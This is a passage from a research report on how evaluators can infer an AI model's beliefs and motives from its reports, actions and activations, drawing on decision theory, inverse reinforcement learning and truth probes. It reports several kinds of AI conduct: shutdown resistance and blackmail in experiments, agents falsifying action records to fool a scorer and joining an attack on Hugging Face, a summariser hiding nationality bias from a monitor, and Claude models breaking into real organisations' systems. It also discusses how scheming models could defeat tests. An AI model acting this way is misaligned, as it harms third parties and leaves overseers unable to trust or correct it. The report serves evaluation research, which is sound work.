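*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* also reports that models showed more self-preserving behaviour when they wrote in their reasoning that they believed the situation was real than when they wrote that it was a test. This counts against the reassuring explanation that the blackmail was only play-acting. If models blackmailed people because they thought the situation was a test, they should have done it more often when they wrote that it was one.

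But this comparison sorts the runs by belief reports, so it relies on the reports being accurate. Nobody assigned the beliefs at random either, so whatever led a model to treat the threat as serious in a particular run may also have led it to blackmail the supervisor.

Even accurate reports would not show why a model behaved well. A model that thinks it is being tested might hold back because it expects someone to be watching, or because it takes the scene for an ethics exercise and gives the expected answer. In the shutdown experiment, Gemini suspected a test in runs where it resisted. In the blackmail experiment, restraint was more common when models suspected a test. A wish to do well on the test could explain both results, if the models thought the first experiment tested ingenuity and the second tested ethics.

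The researchers also tried to leave the models with no reason for blackmail except survival. In a version that a commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post quotes, they gave the models no explicit goal and said that the replacement system had the same goals as the current one. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, but others wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the replacement. Those models still had a reason besides survival, because the researchers had changed the scenario without changing what the models believed about it. The researchers suspected that the blackmail came from a mixture of a desire for survival, bad reasoning and suspicion of the setup.

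### Taking the scene for fiction

Role-play raises the same problem for lies. Smith and colleagues looked at a MASK case in which the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the president arrives to ask whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its character snapping to attention with a calm face and giving the president its word that the documents were secure.

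MASK would count this as a lie. But narrating facial expressions is common in novels and unusual in actual deception. If Gemini took the prompt for a writing exercise, it may have had no deceptive intent, because it didn't expect to change anyone's beliefs.

Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to encounter such prompts in real use, and asked the same about prompts that real developers had written. Every model except Gemma found most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than the real ones, and the larger, newer models were generally the most sceptical.

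The question itself might have caused the doubt, so they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro the less leading question of what job the prompt's writer most probably had. It very often answered that the writer was an AI safety or machine learning researcher for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones.

This is good evidence that Gemini can recognise the prompts as artificial, but weaker evidence that it did so while playing the part, since it may not think about realism until someone asks. The answers are also Gemini's reports of its own beliefs, though it had no obvious reason to lie about a stranger's job.

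A model can be unsafe even when its false statement has an innocent explanation. If it mistakes a real situation for a story, it could tell a real person the same false things it would say in fiction, without intending to deceive them.

### Reflexes and plans

A model can also mislead people without planning to. Smith and colleagues adapt a scheme that Mitchell and Thompson proposed for animals in 1986. In passive deception, such as the stick insect's, the animal does nothing in particular. In conditioned deception, it responds to a cue, by instinct or from habit. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, and a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden. Tactical deception, like a poker player's bluff, depends on what the deceiver expects someone else to believe.

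The owner thinks her dog needs the toilet, but the dog may never have considered what she thinks. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when she is clearly sceptical. It is probably acting from habit if it goes on whining in the same way, but it may be keeping track of what she believes if it gives up or tries something else. The general test is to change what an agent believes about its audience, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent acts differently.

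Smith and colleagues apply the distinction to a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained in 2025 to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It could have been planning to hide its bias, or it could have picked up a habit of writing unkindly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, because the training was so narrow. One could test this by convincing the model that nobody would check the summaries. If it then mentioned nationality openly, it had probably been writing with the monitor in mind.

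A wrong answer can also look deceptive without being meant to deceive. In another example from Smith and colleagues, a user says that a correct answer would help him build a bioweapon and demands a single letter. Gemma often gave the wrong letter, then explained that it had done so to obstruct him. A liar who wanted to be believed would have left out the explanation. Gemma may have been trying to refuse while following the format, although they allow that it might have wanted to deceive him and been unable to leave the explanation out.

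The counterfactual test has two weaknesses. The first is that an agent can learn separate habits for separate cues. A dog that stops whining when its owner frowns may only have learned that a frown means it won't be let into the garden. Testing with unfamiliar cues reduces this problem. The second weakness is more serious: the test works only if the evaluator succeeds in changing the agent's belief. Suppose a researcher tells a scheming model that nobody is monitoring it, and the model suspects a trap. It will behave as before, and the researcher will conclude that it was acting from habit, so the test is most likely to miss scheming in models that distrust the researcher.

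### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks when about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the automatic scorer worked, although the obvious guess was that they wanted to steal the answers.

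The agents' attempts to fool the scorer make sense only in light of what they believed. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a piece of secret data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, but the agents had worked out how to produce the flags anyway. They believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for getting a flag the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI had never set up that check, and as far as the investigators could tell, the agents could simply have submitted the flags. An observer who assumed the agents knew this would have had to look for some other motive.

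The investigators used about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so they were probably not trying to steal a legitimate solution.

The agents' deception also followed their beliefs about the scorer quite closely. Many looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, which they expected the scorer to read. They showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, which they seemed to think it would not read. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that wrote about tampering wanted to fool the scorer, not people. This looks much more like the poker player's bluff than the opossum's playing dead, although nobody varied the agents' beliefs to check.

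Judging whether the agents were generous also requires knowing what they believed. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might help the others. An agent that believes it has already failed gives up little by volunteering, so this may not have been the self-sacrifice it appears to be. The recruiting agents often looked for volunteers who were nearly out of budget, and they told at least one that it had no score left to lose.

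Even so, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and joined the attack while recognising it was unethical and outside their task. The researchers also describe an agent that judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out. Since other agents had also seen that the attack was wrong, a difference in belief may not explain why this one refused. It may have cared more about avoiding harm.

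"Helping peers" could cover several motives. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which AI models acted to preserve other models, and did so more when they knew that other models were present. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human protectiveness, avoiding harm to others in general, or showing something like solidarity among AIs. A model could act on any of these motives only if it knew about another model, so the effect of that knowledge doesn't help choose between them.

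There are good reasons to be cautious about the investigators' conclusion. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified actions, though the ones they found were small tests. The case for the motive also depends heavily on the written reasoning of the agents under investigation, which is still a kind of report, even though OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

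Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found a smaller set of incidents. In six runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a setup error. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what each model thought its targets were.

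| Model | What it believed, according to its reasoning | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised in all four runs that the target was real | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation | Continued |
| An internal research model | Assumed that the target was simulated, then concluded that it was real | Stopped |

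Anthropic saw no evidence in any run of "a model pursuing a goal of its own". It says the models were doing the task it had set, mostly under a false belief about where they were. It also says that models which recognised a system as real and carried on had assumed this was part of the challenge. But in its detailed account, Anthropic mentions that assumption for only two of the four Opus runs. For the other two, it describes no false belief that would excuse the model for continuing.

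Mythos 5 is a harder case. It wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, and it never reconsidered. The belief may have been an honest mistake, but a model that badly wants to finish its task also has a reason to conclude that nobody will get hurt. If the motive helped produce the belief, an evaluator can't use the belief as independent evidence that the motive was innocent.

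### Does the motive matter if the harm is done?

Claude's belief that the organisations it broke into were imaginary did not make them any better off. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour in the lengths it went to, "regardless of what it believed about its environment". One might conclude that evaluators should count harmful actions and ignore beliefs.

For many purposes, such as fixing a faulty test environment or notifying the victims, nobody needs a theory of Claude's motives. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that developers can measure sycophancy and train it away without deciding whether the model intends to flatter anyone.

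A count of harmful actions isn't enough to predict what the model will do in an untested situation. If Claude attacked real organisations only because it thought they were simulated, accurate instructions should prevent a repeat. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly stated which systems were off limits would probably have prevented the attacks. If Claude cared more about finishing the task than about the harm, accurate instructions would help much less.

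Rajamanoharan and Nanda draw the same distinction between accidents, which neither the user nor the model intended, and a model pursuing its own agenda. A critic replying to their post says this distinction offers little comfort, because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown and can work this out afresh in every conversation without a lasting survival drive. Developers can't forbid every behaviour that this reasoning would lead to, because they won't think of them all.

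A defender of the post answers that if one sentence in a prompt can reliably put obedience above the model's other goals, the worst dangers become fairly tractable. A goal that the model brought to every conversation would be much harder to override. The disagreement is about how far instructions control models' goals, and the evidence is mixed. Stating clearly that obedience took precedence eliminated resistance to shutdown in Gemini, o3 and o4-mini, but Grok 4 still had a 2% resistance rate under Palisade Research's strongest wording. In simulated trials from a later robot demonstration, Palisade again found that explicit instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it.

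None of these tests involved serious harm, so whether their results extend to emergencies also depends on the motive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. An agent that cared about people would update its beliefs and stop, even if it had ignored an unexplained interruption during a maths quiz. An agent that didn't care about people could learn the same thing and carry on.

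The objection is weakest for models that can tell when they are being tested. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* notes that a model might behave well because it shares our values or because it knows that someone is evaluating it. Counting harmful actions would give these two kinds of model the same score in every test they recognised, and they would behave differently only when they believed that nobody was checking.

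## How much do actions reveal about beliefs and motives?

An evaluator who could see every choice an AI would make, including when it thinks nobody is checking, still could not determine from those choices alone what the AI believes or wants. Very different combinations of belief and motive can produce exactly the same choices.

### Two AIs that always agree

Suppose an AI has to decide whether to ship some code or hold it. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the code is flawed. Its utility, a number for how much it wants an outcome, is −3 for shipping flawed code, 1 for shipping safe code and 0 for holding the code. Its expected utility from shipping is 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, which is more than the 0 from holding, so it ships.

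A second AI thinks there is a 60% chance of a flaw. Its utility is −1 for shipping flawed code and 2 for shipping safe code. Its expected utility from shipping is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2, which is also 0.2, so it ships too.

The first AI is a careful optimist and the second is a careless pessimist, which ships code that it believes is probably flawed. Most users would want to know which one they had, but giving the AIs more options doesn't help to tell them apart. Suppose they can also ship the code with a switch for going back to the old version. If the first AI's utility for this is −0.5 when the code is flawed and 0.75 when it is safe, its expected utility is 0.5. If the second AI's utilities are −1/6 and 1.5, its expected utility is also 0.5, and both AIs choose the switch.

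The second AI's utilities come from a general recipe. Let *P*(*s*) be the probability that the first AI gives to a state *s*, such as "the code is flawed", and let *U*(*a*, *s*) be its utility for taking action *a* in that state. Pick any positive number *k*(*s*) for each state. Multiply each probability by its *k*(*s*), and divide by the total, *Z* = Σ *k*(*s*)*P*(*s*), so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Then divide each utility by the *k*(*s*) of its state. The new expected utility of an action is

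Σ [*k*(*s*)*P*(*s*)/*Z*] × [*U*(*a*, *s*)/*k*(*s*)] = (1/*Z*) Σ *P*(*s*)*U*(*a*, *s*).

The *k*(*s*) cancel out, leaving every action's expected utility divided by the same positive number, *Z*, so the AI ranks its actions as before. In the example, *k* is 3 for the flawed state and 1/2 for the safe state, and *Z* is 1.

With the right utilities, any belief strictly between 0 and 1 fits the same behaviour.

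| Believed chance of a flaw | Utility of shipping flawed code | Utility of shipping safe code | Expected utility of shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −12 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| 20% | −3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 60% | −1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | −0.67 | 8 | 0.2 |

The choices reveal only the product of probability and utility in each state, which is −0.6 for flawed code and 0.8 for safe code in every row. Similarly, a report under a scoring rule revealed only the sum of a belief and a side benefit.

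The evaluator could tell the two AIs apart by asking "is this code probably safe?" if both answered honestly, but the evaluator turned to actions to avoid relying on honest answers. The evaluator could also try to convince both AIs that the chance of a flaw is 50%. The first would then hold the code and the second would still ship it, but the evaluator would have to be sure that both had been convinced.

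### What a prize is worth in each state

The recipe works only if an outcome can be worth more in one state than in another, which decision theorists call state-dependent utility. In the earlier example, the homeowner's utility is state-dependent because money is worth more to them after a flood.

Ruling out the rescaling makes beliefs much easier to find. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) mention in *General agents contain world models*, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality, those choices fit a unique utility function and a unique set of beliefs. His axioms include the assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state, which rules out the rescaling.

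Choices do not show which prizes keep their value from one state to another. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made this point with currencies in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). In a simplified version with two states, a dollar buys 100 yen in the first and 200 in the second. Suppose a trader is indifferent between winning $1 in the first state and winning $1 in the second. If dollars keep their value, she must think the two states equally likely. But $1 is 100 yen in the first state and 200 yen in the second, so she is also indifferent between those two prizes. If yen keep their value, she must think the first state twice as likely as the second. The same choices therefore give the first state a probability of 1/2 or 2/3, depending on which currency the observer treats as stable.

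An observer can at least make a reasonable guess about what a dollar is worth to a person. It is harder to say what keeps a constant value for an AI. For example, a coding agent might care about its score only when it expects the score to be used to retrain it.

Many combinations of preferences and expectations can be consistent with the same choices, so economists who estimate preferences from choices usually have to assume what people expected. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski recommended asking people directly what probabilities they assign to events. This is sensible advice for surveys, where most people have little reason to lie about whether they expect to lose their job. But using this method on an AI whose motives are in doubt means relying on its reports of its own beliefs, which it may have reason to falsify.

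### Agents that make mistakes

The careful optimist and the careless pessimist were both perfectly rational, given their beliefs. If the agent might also be irrational, many more motives could explain its actions.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) were concerned with AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but their central theorem holds for any agent. They split an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the agent's skill and biases. They mention false beliefs as one reason people depart from ideal behaviour, so beliefs belong in the planner.

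Even in the easiest case for the observer, who already knows what the agent would do in every situation and how the environment works, every possible reward function fits the behaviour. The proof is that for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour.

Suppose an AI ships code when the tests pass and holds it back when they fail. A sensible explanation is that it wants working code and understands tests. Four other explanations follow from Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions.

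| Planner | Reward function | What this means for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows a fixed policy | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and follows a routine |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever it actually does, 0 for anything else | It wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever it actually does, 0 for anything else | It hates everything it does and always makes the worst choice |
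| The sensible planner, reversed | The sensible reward, reversed | It wants broken code and always gets it wrong |

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule these out, even though they seem absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and reward function together. Any such program also describes the behaviour, because running the planner on the reward produces that behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The first three explanations in the table are among the simplest available because they add almost nothing to that description. For example, "take the action with the highest reward" needs little more than a loop. The fourth is the sensible explanation with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple as the sensible one.

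Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how irrational the agent is and in what ways. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of their behaviour has to specify how much of each price was a mistake. The behaviour doesn't contain this information, and observers from different cultures, or even the same observer on different days, may judge it differently.

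The argument has a loophole, which they acknowledge. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. They exclude such languages by requiring simple operations to have short programs. This seems fair, since an inventor would already have to know the sensible explanation to assign it a single character.

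The choice between these explanations matters because they predict the same behaviour only while the planner stays the same. If developers improve the AI's reasoning, an AI that wanted working code will produce more of it, while one that wanted broken code but kept failing to produce it will start to succeed. The right way to satisfy the agent also depends on which explanation is true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, for someone who knows nothing about the true reward function, any course of action could turn out at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

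They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what an agent is likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that no amount of observation can supply them. People must share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about one another's motives. But people developed them for dealing with other people. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody has a list of drives for language models, which suggests that the same assumptions may be a poor guide to an AI.

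### Inferring goals from a known world

An observer who already knows an agent's beliefs can learn a good deal about its motives from its actions, and vice versa. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act in ways that earn it reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an agent's behaviour and a model of how the world works, and looks for a reward function that would make the behaviour sensible.

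Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork where the left corridor leads to a charging station and the right one to a depot, and it turns left. An observer with a correct map will infer that the robot wants to charge. If the observer's map had the corridors swapped, the same turn would suggest that the robot wants to reach the depot.

Some ambiguity remains even with the right map. Doubling every reward would not change the robot's actions, but this is harmless because the robot would still prefer the same things. A more serious ambiguity arises if the charging station is next to a window, since the robot may be going there for the view. The observer could resolve this by moving the charger. More generally, as Armstrong and Mindermann explain, watching an agent act perfectly in a wide enough range of environments removes this sort of ambiguity, but not the ambiguity between planner and reward,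 which arises because the agent might not be acting perfectly.

Many versions of the method therefore allow for random errors by assuming the agent takes better actions more often. This assumption describes people better than perfect rationality does, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human errors follow patterns. If someone makes the same mistake every day, researchers using the method will conclude that she likes the result.

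False beliefs cause the same problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face feared a check that did not exist. An algorithm given their true environment might infer that they simply enjoyed tampering with records.

### Inferring beliefs from known goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked on the remaining direction, recovering a world model from an agent's behaviour and goals. Their world model is the probability that each action will lead from one state of the environment to another. They recover it by giving the agent choices between incompatible goals.

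In one thought experiment, a robot is next to a button that sometimes opens a door. An observer wants to know how often the button works, without pressing it. The observer gives the robot the goal of raising one arm and then pressing the button 50 times. The robot succeeds if it raises its left arm and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it raises its right arm and the door opens more than *k* times.

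The first movement shows which alternative the robot is aiming for. If the button works half the time and *k* is 10, a competent robot raises its right arm, because the door is almost certain to open more than 10 times. If *k* is 40, it raises its left. When the observer tries each *k* in turn, a perfect robot switches from right to left at 25, and the observer estimates the probability as 25/50. The observer infers the probability from a bet, without the robot saying anything about the button, much as the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed to do for people in the 1920s.

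Real agents are not perfect, so Richens and colleagues define a failure rate, δ. An agent with failure rate δ achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of success. They also define a goal's depth, *n*, as the number of sub-goals the agent must complete in order. Each press counts as two sub-goals, one for pressing the button and one for the result, and the raised arm adds one more, so 50 presses make a depth of 101. If *P* is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

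√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

| True probability | Depth | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 401 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0 | 0.014 |

An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 still reveals so much because it can pick the worse alternative only when that alternative has at least half the better one's chance of success. With 50 presses and a button that works half the time, this is true only when *k* is between 23 and 26. The robot must therefore switch arms between 23 and 27, which gives an estimate between 0.46 and 0.54.

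In the last row of the table, where the true probability is 0.01, the error can be larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not have learned about rare events. A safety evaluator may care most about rare events like a command destroying a database.

They tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With the depth set to 100, the average error fell from 0.156 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.032 for agents trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not strictly apply, but the estimates were still good on average. However, these agents planned with an explicit model of the environment. The algorithm could not see that model, but the experiment does not show how well the method would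 work on a system such as a language model.

### Limits of the method

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, even a perfect agent's actions reveal nothing about the probabilities of those outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how good it is. For example, a robot that presses the better of two buttons does the same thing whether the buttons work 90% and 80% of the time or 9% and 8%.

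The original proof also assumes that the agent never acts at random and can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For an agent that may act at random, the failure rate must be below 1/2, since otherwise the agent could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin. The guarantee is also weaker. For 50 presses, a probability of 0.5 and no failures, the largest possible error rises from 0.07 to about 0.11.

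Cifuentes also found that much simpler questions are enough for an agent that never acts at random. The observer can ask the robot to choose between opening the door *r* times in a row and failing to open it *s* times in a row. If a perfect robot prefers seven failures in a row to one success, but prefers one success to eight failures in a row, the button must work about 19% to 20% of the time.

In the result for agents that can't see their whole environment, even an agent to which every state looks the same can satisfy the theorem's goals by moving at random, provided it first makes the right choice between the two alternatives. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals concerned only what it could see, the agent would not always need to know the underlying probabilities.

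The theorem is also limited in a way that matters more for this report, because it recovers facts about the environment, not the agent's beliefs about it. It works because an agent that succeeds at enough goals must have got the probabilities roughly right. To recover beliefs, including mistaken ones, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own world model, rather than in reality. The same algorithm then returns that model, with the same limit on the error.

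Both versions require the agent to pursue the goals it is given. Suppose the robot believes that the button works half the time but wants the observer to think it works only 30% of the time. It can raise its left arm whenever *k* is 15 or more, as a robot that believed 30% would. The algorithm will then estimate 0.3. It takes only the first movement as input, so nobody sees the robot go on to press the button.

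If someone did make the robot continue, its deception would make it fail nearly every time, because at *k* = 15 it has chosen an alternative with a 0.3% chance of success over one with a 99.7% chance. Richens and colleagues reasonably say that people can measure competence. But to know that the robot had done badly, the observer would have to know how well a perfect robot could have done, which depends on how often the button works. An observer who can run the test and count how often the door opens doesn't need the robot's opinion. For things that only the AI understands, the observer has to assume that it is trying to succeed.

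### Known motives and accurate beliefs

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an evaluator may be unable to predict what an AI will do in a new environment, even if the evaluator knows exactly what the AI wants and knows that its beliefs about its training environment are accurate.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It wants patients to recover, and it has learned exactly how often they do on each treatment and how recovery is correlated with blood pressure, which is either high or low. In training, 40% of patients recover on A and 60% on B, so the AI prefers B. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the training patients had.

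Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything the AI saw in training but disagree about the new patients.

| Situation | Recovery on A | Recovery on B | Treatment the AI prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, under either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The disagreement concerns only the 60% of patients whose blood pressure the drug changes. For the other 40%, training establishes that half recover on A and all recover on B, which gives B an advantage of 0.2 across all patients. For the patients whose blood pressure changes, the AI could believe anything from "all recover on A and none on B" to the reverse. These beliefs can shift B's advantage by up to 0.6 in either direction, so the AI could put it anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. This range is narrower than the −1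 to 1 possible with no information, but the AI could still believe either treatment is better.

If the drug changed the blood pressure of only one patient in ten, the uncertainty would be much smaller. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out an action. The condition is easier to meet when the new situation was already common in training. If the AI knows only that something has changed, and nobody knows what it thinks has changed, an observer cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any action.

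Slightly weaker assumptions about the AI's beliefs or motives widen the range again.

| What the evaluator knows about the AI | Lowest possible advantage of B | Highest possible advantage of B |
|---|---|---|
| It wants recovery, and its training beliefs are exact | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| It wants recovery, and its training beliefs are off by at most 0.1 | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| Its own idea of health applies to at least 90% of patients who test as healthy | −0.64 | 0.82 |
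| Nothing | −1 | 1 |

The third row covers an AI whose learned goal is close but not identical to the intended one. Bellot and colleagues can still draw some conclusions about such an AI if they know how closely the two goals match. If they know nothing about the match, the last row applies.

The AI's view of its own conduct can be even harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes that a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group, which is one definition of a fair decision. They prove that the AI's behaviour can never show that it believes its decision was unfair in this sense, or that it believes the decision was close to fair. Its beliefs about harm are a little easier to infer. If the evaluator knows only that 60% of patients recover on the chosen treatment and 40% would recover on the alternative, the AI may believe that its choice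 harmed nobody, or that it harmed up to 40% of patients.

Asking the AI to pursue many different goals, as Richens and colleagues do, would not necessarily show what it believes about cause and effect. They note that an agent can be perfect at every goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. An AI that knows how often blood pressure and recovery go together may still not know what happens when a drug changes the blood pressure.

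An AI's actions reveal more about its beliefs and motives if it has learned from more environments. If the AI had also learned from a trial in which patients took the second drug, its beliefs about those patients would be accurate too, and an evaluator with the trial data could work out which treatment it prefers. Knowing some causal facts, such as that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, also narrows the possible explanations for its actions. But someone has to run the trial first, and a trial is much harder to arrange for an AI that believes it has escaped human oversight.

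## Can interpretability reveal beliefs without relying on a report?

An AI that wants to mislead people can choose its words and actions to do so, but its internal computation may be harder to fake. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers called activations, which pass through a series of layers before the model produces each word of its answer. Anyone with full access to the model can record these activations. If they encode what the model takes to be true, researchers could read the belief from them, compare it with the model's answer, and infer a motive from any mismatch.

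Another reason to look inside a model, from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), is that researchers can see every number in it, change any of them, and start again from exactly the same state, which nobody can do with a person.

### What a reading would add

After the code reviewer in the worked example said "safe", three cases were equally likely: an honest AI that believed the code was safe, a deceptive AI that believed the same, and a deceptive AI that believed the code was flawed. Suppose an interpretability method could read the AI's belief perfectly. If the belief was "flawed", only the last case would remain, and the lie would be exposed. If it was "safe", the other two would remain, and the probability that the AI was honest would be 1/2, the same as before it said anything. Even a perfect method would therefore catch this deceiver only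 when it said something it believed to be false.

Real methods make mistakes. If a method reads the belief correctly 90% of the time in all three cases, then after a reading of "flawed" the probability that the AI is lying is

0.9 / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.82.

But suppose the method is right 90% of the time for honest AIs and only half the time for deceptive ones. The same reading then gives

0.5 / (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 0.45.

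An evaluator who tested the method only on honest AIs would believe the first figure even though the second was correct. So a method's accuracy figure means little unless we know how its developers established what the model believed during testing.

### Training a truth probe

The usual method is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the procedure in an earlier piece, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (2023). Researchers write a few thousand simple statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and label each one true or false. They feed each statement to the model and record the activations at the last word, because only there can the activations reflect the whole sentence. The probe's input is these numbers, without the sentence itself. In the simplest version it computes

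*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *c*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *c* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *w* and *c* until *p* is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The researchers then try the probe on statements it was not trained on.

People label the statements by whether they are true, not by whether the model believes them, so the method assumes that the model believes the true ones and disbelieves the false ones. That is fair for statements about Paris and penguins, and it doesn't depend on the model's honesty.

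Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes this way using 6,084 statements about six subjects, such as animals and cities. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, and the probes did fairly well. Herrmann and Levinstein got similar results with a different model, LLaMA 30B, but five of the six probes they tried on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", did worse than chance. On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the sentences were negated, even after the probes had trained on some other negated sentences.

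The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the original statements, such as "true and contains no negation". Adding negated sentences to the training data can remove that confusion. Others are harder to remove, because trainers can only use statements whose truth is settled, and nearly all of these are also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe that had learned "scientists accept this" would pass every test, then give the wrong answer about the model's belief when the model privately disagreed with the scientists.

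The most troublesome confusion for the circularity problem is between what the model believes and what it would say if asked. In an honest model, the two match on every statement used to train the probe, so training can't favour one over the other. They differ when the model lies, which is when an evaluator needs the probe.

These particular failures may be partly due to the choice of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein used layers near the end of the model, and a commenter on their piece reports that the best probe on a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, was at layer 22 of 80. But choosing a better layer doesn't provide labels for disputed questions.

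### Looking for truth without labels

Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They started from the idea that if a model represents a statement as true, it should represent the negation as false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe on pairs of statements that contradict each other. If *p*⁺ is the probe's output for a statement and *p*⁻ its output for the negation, training minimises the average of

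(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

Neither term in the formula uses the right answer. The first, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A useless probe that always answered 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises probabilities near 0.5.

Other properties besides truth can make this loss zero. The table gives the outputs of four possible probes for two statements and their negations.

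| What the probe responds to | "The earth orbits the sun" / negation | "The earth is flat" / negation | Loss | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Falsehood | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Absence of "not" | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Nothing | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.25 | – |

The falsehood probe is easy to repair by swapping its two answers, but someone has to know that it needs swapping. The probe that responds to "not" is a more serious problem. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent it by rescaling the activations of the plain and negated statements separately, so that the two groups had the same average and spread. Their probes were often over 80% accurate and did slightly better than the models' own answers. This suggested that a model could represent a statement as true while saying it was false. However, accuracy was only 62.1% on GPT-J, the one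 model in the study with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

When Herrmann and Levinstein tried the method on LLaMA 30B, the loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the minimum possible. In two of the three layers tested, their more flexible probes had learned only to separate plain statements from negated ones, despite the rescaling.

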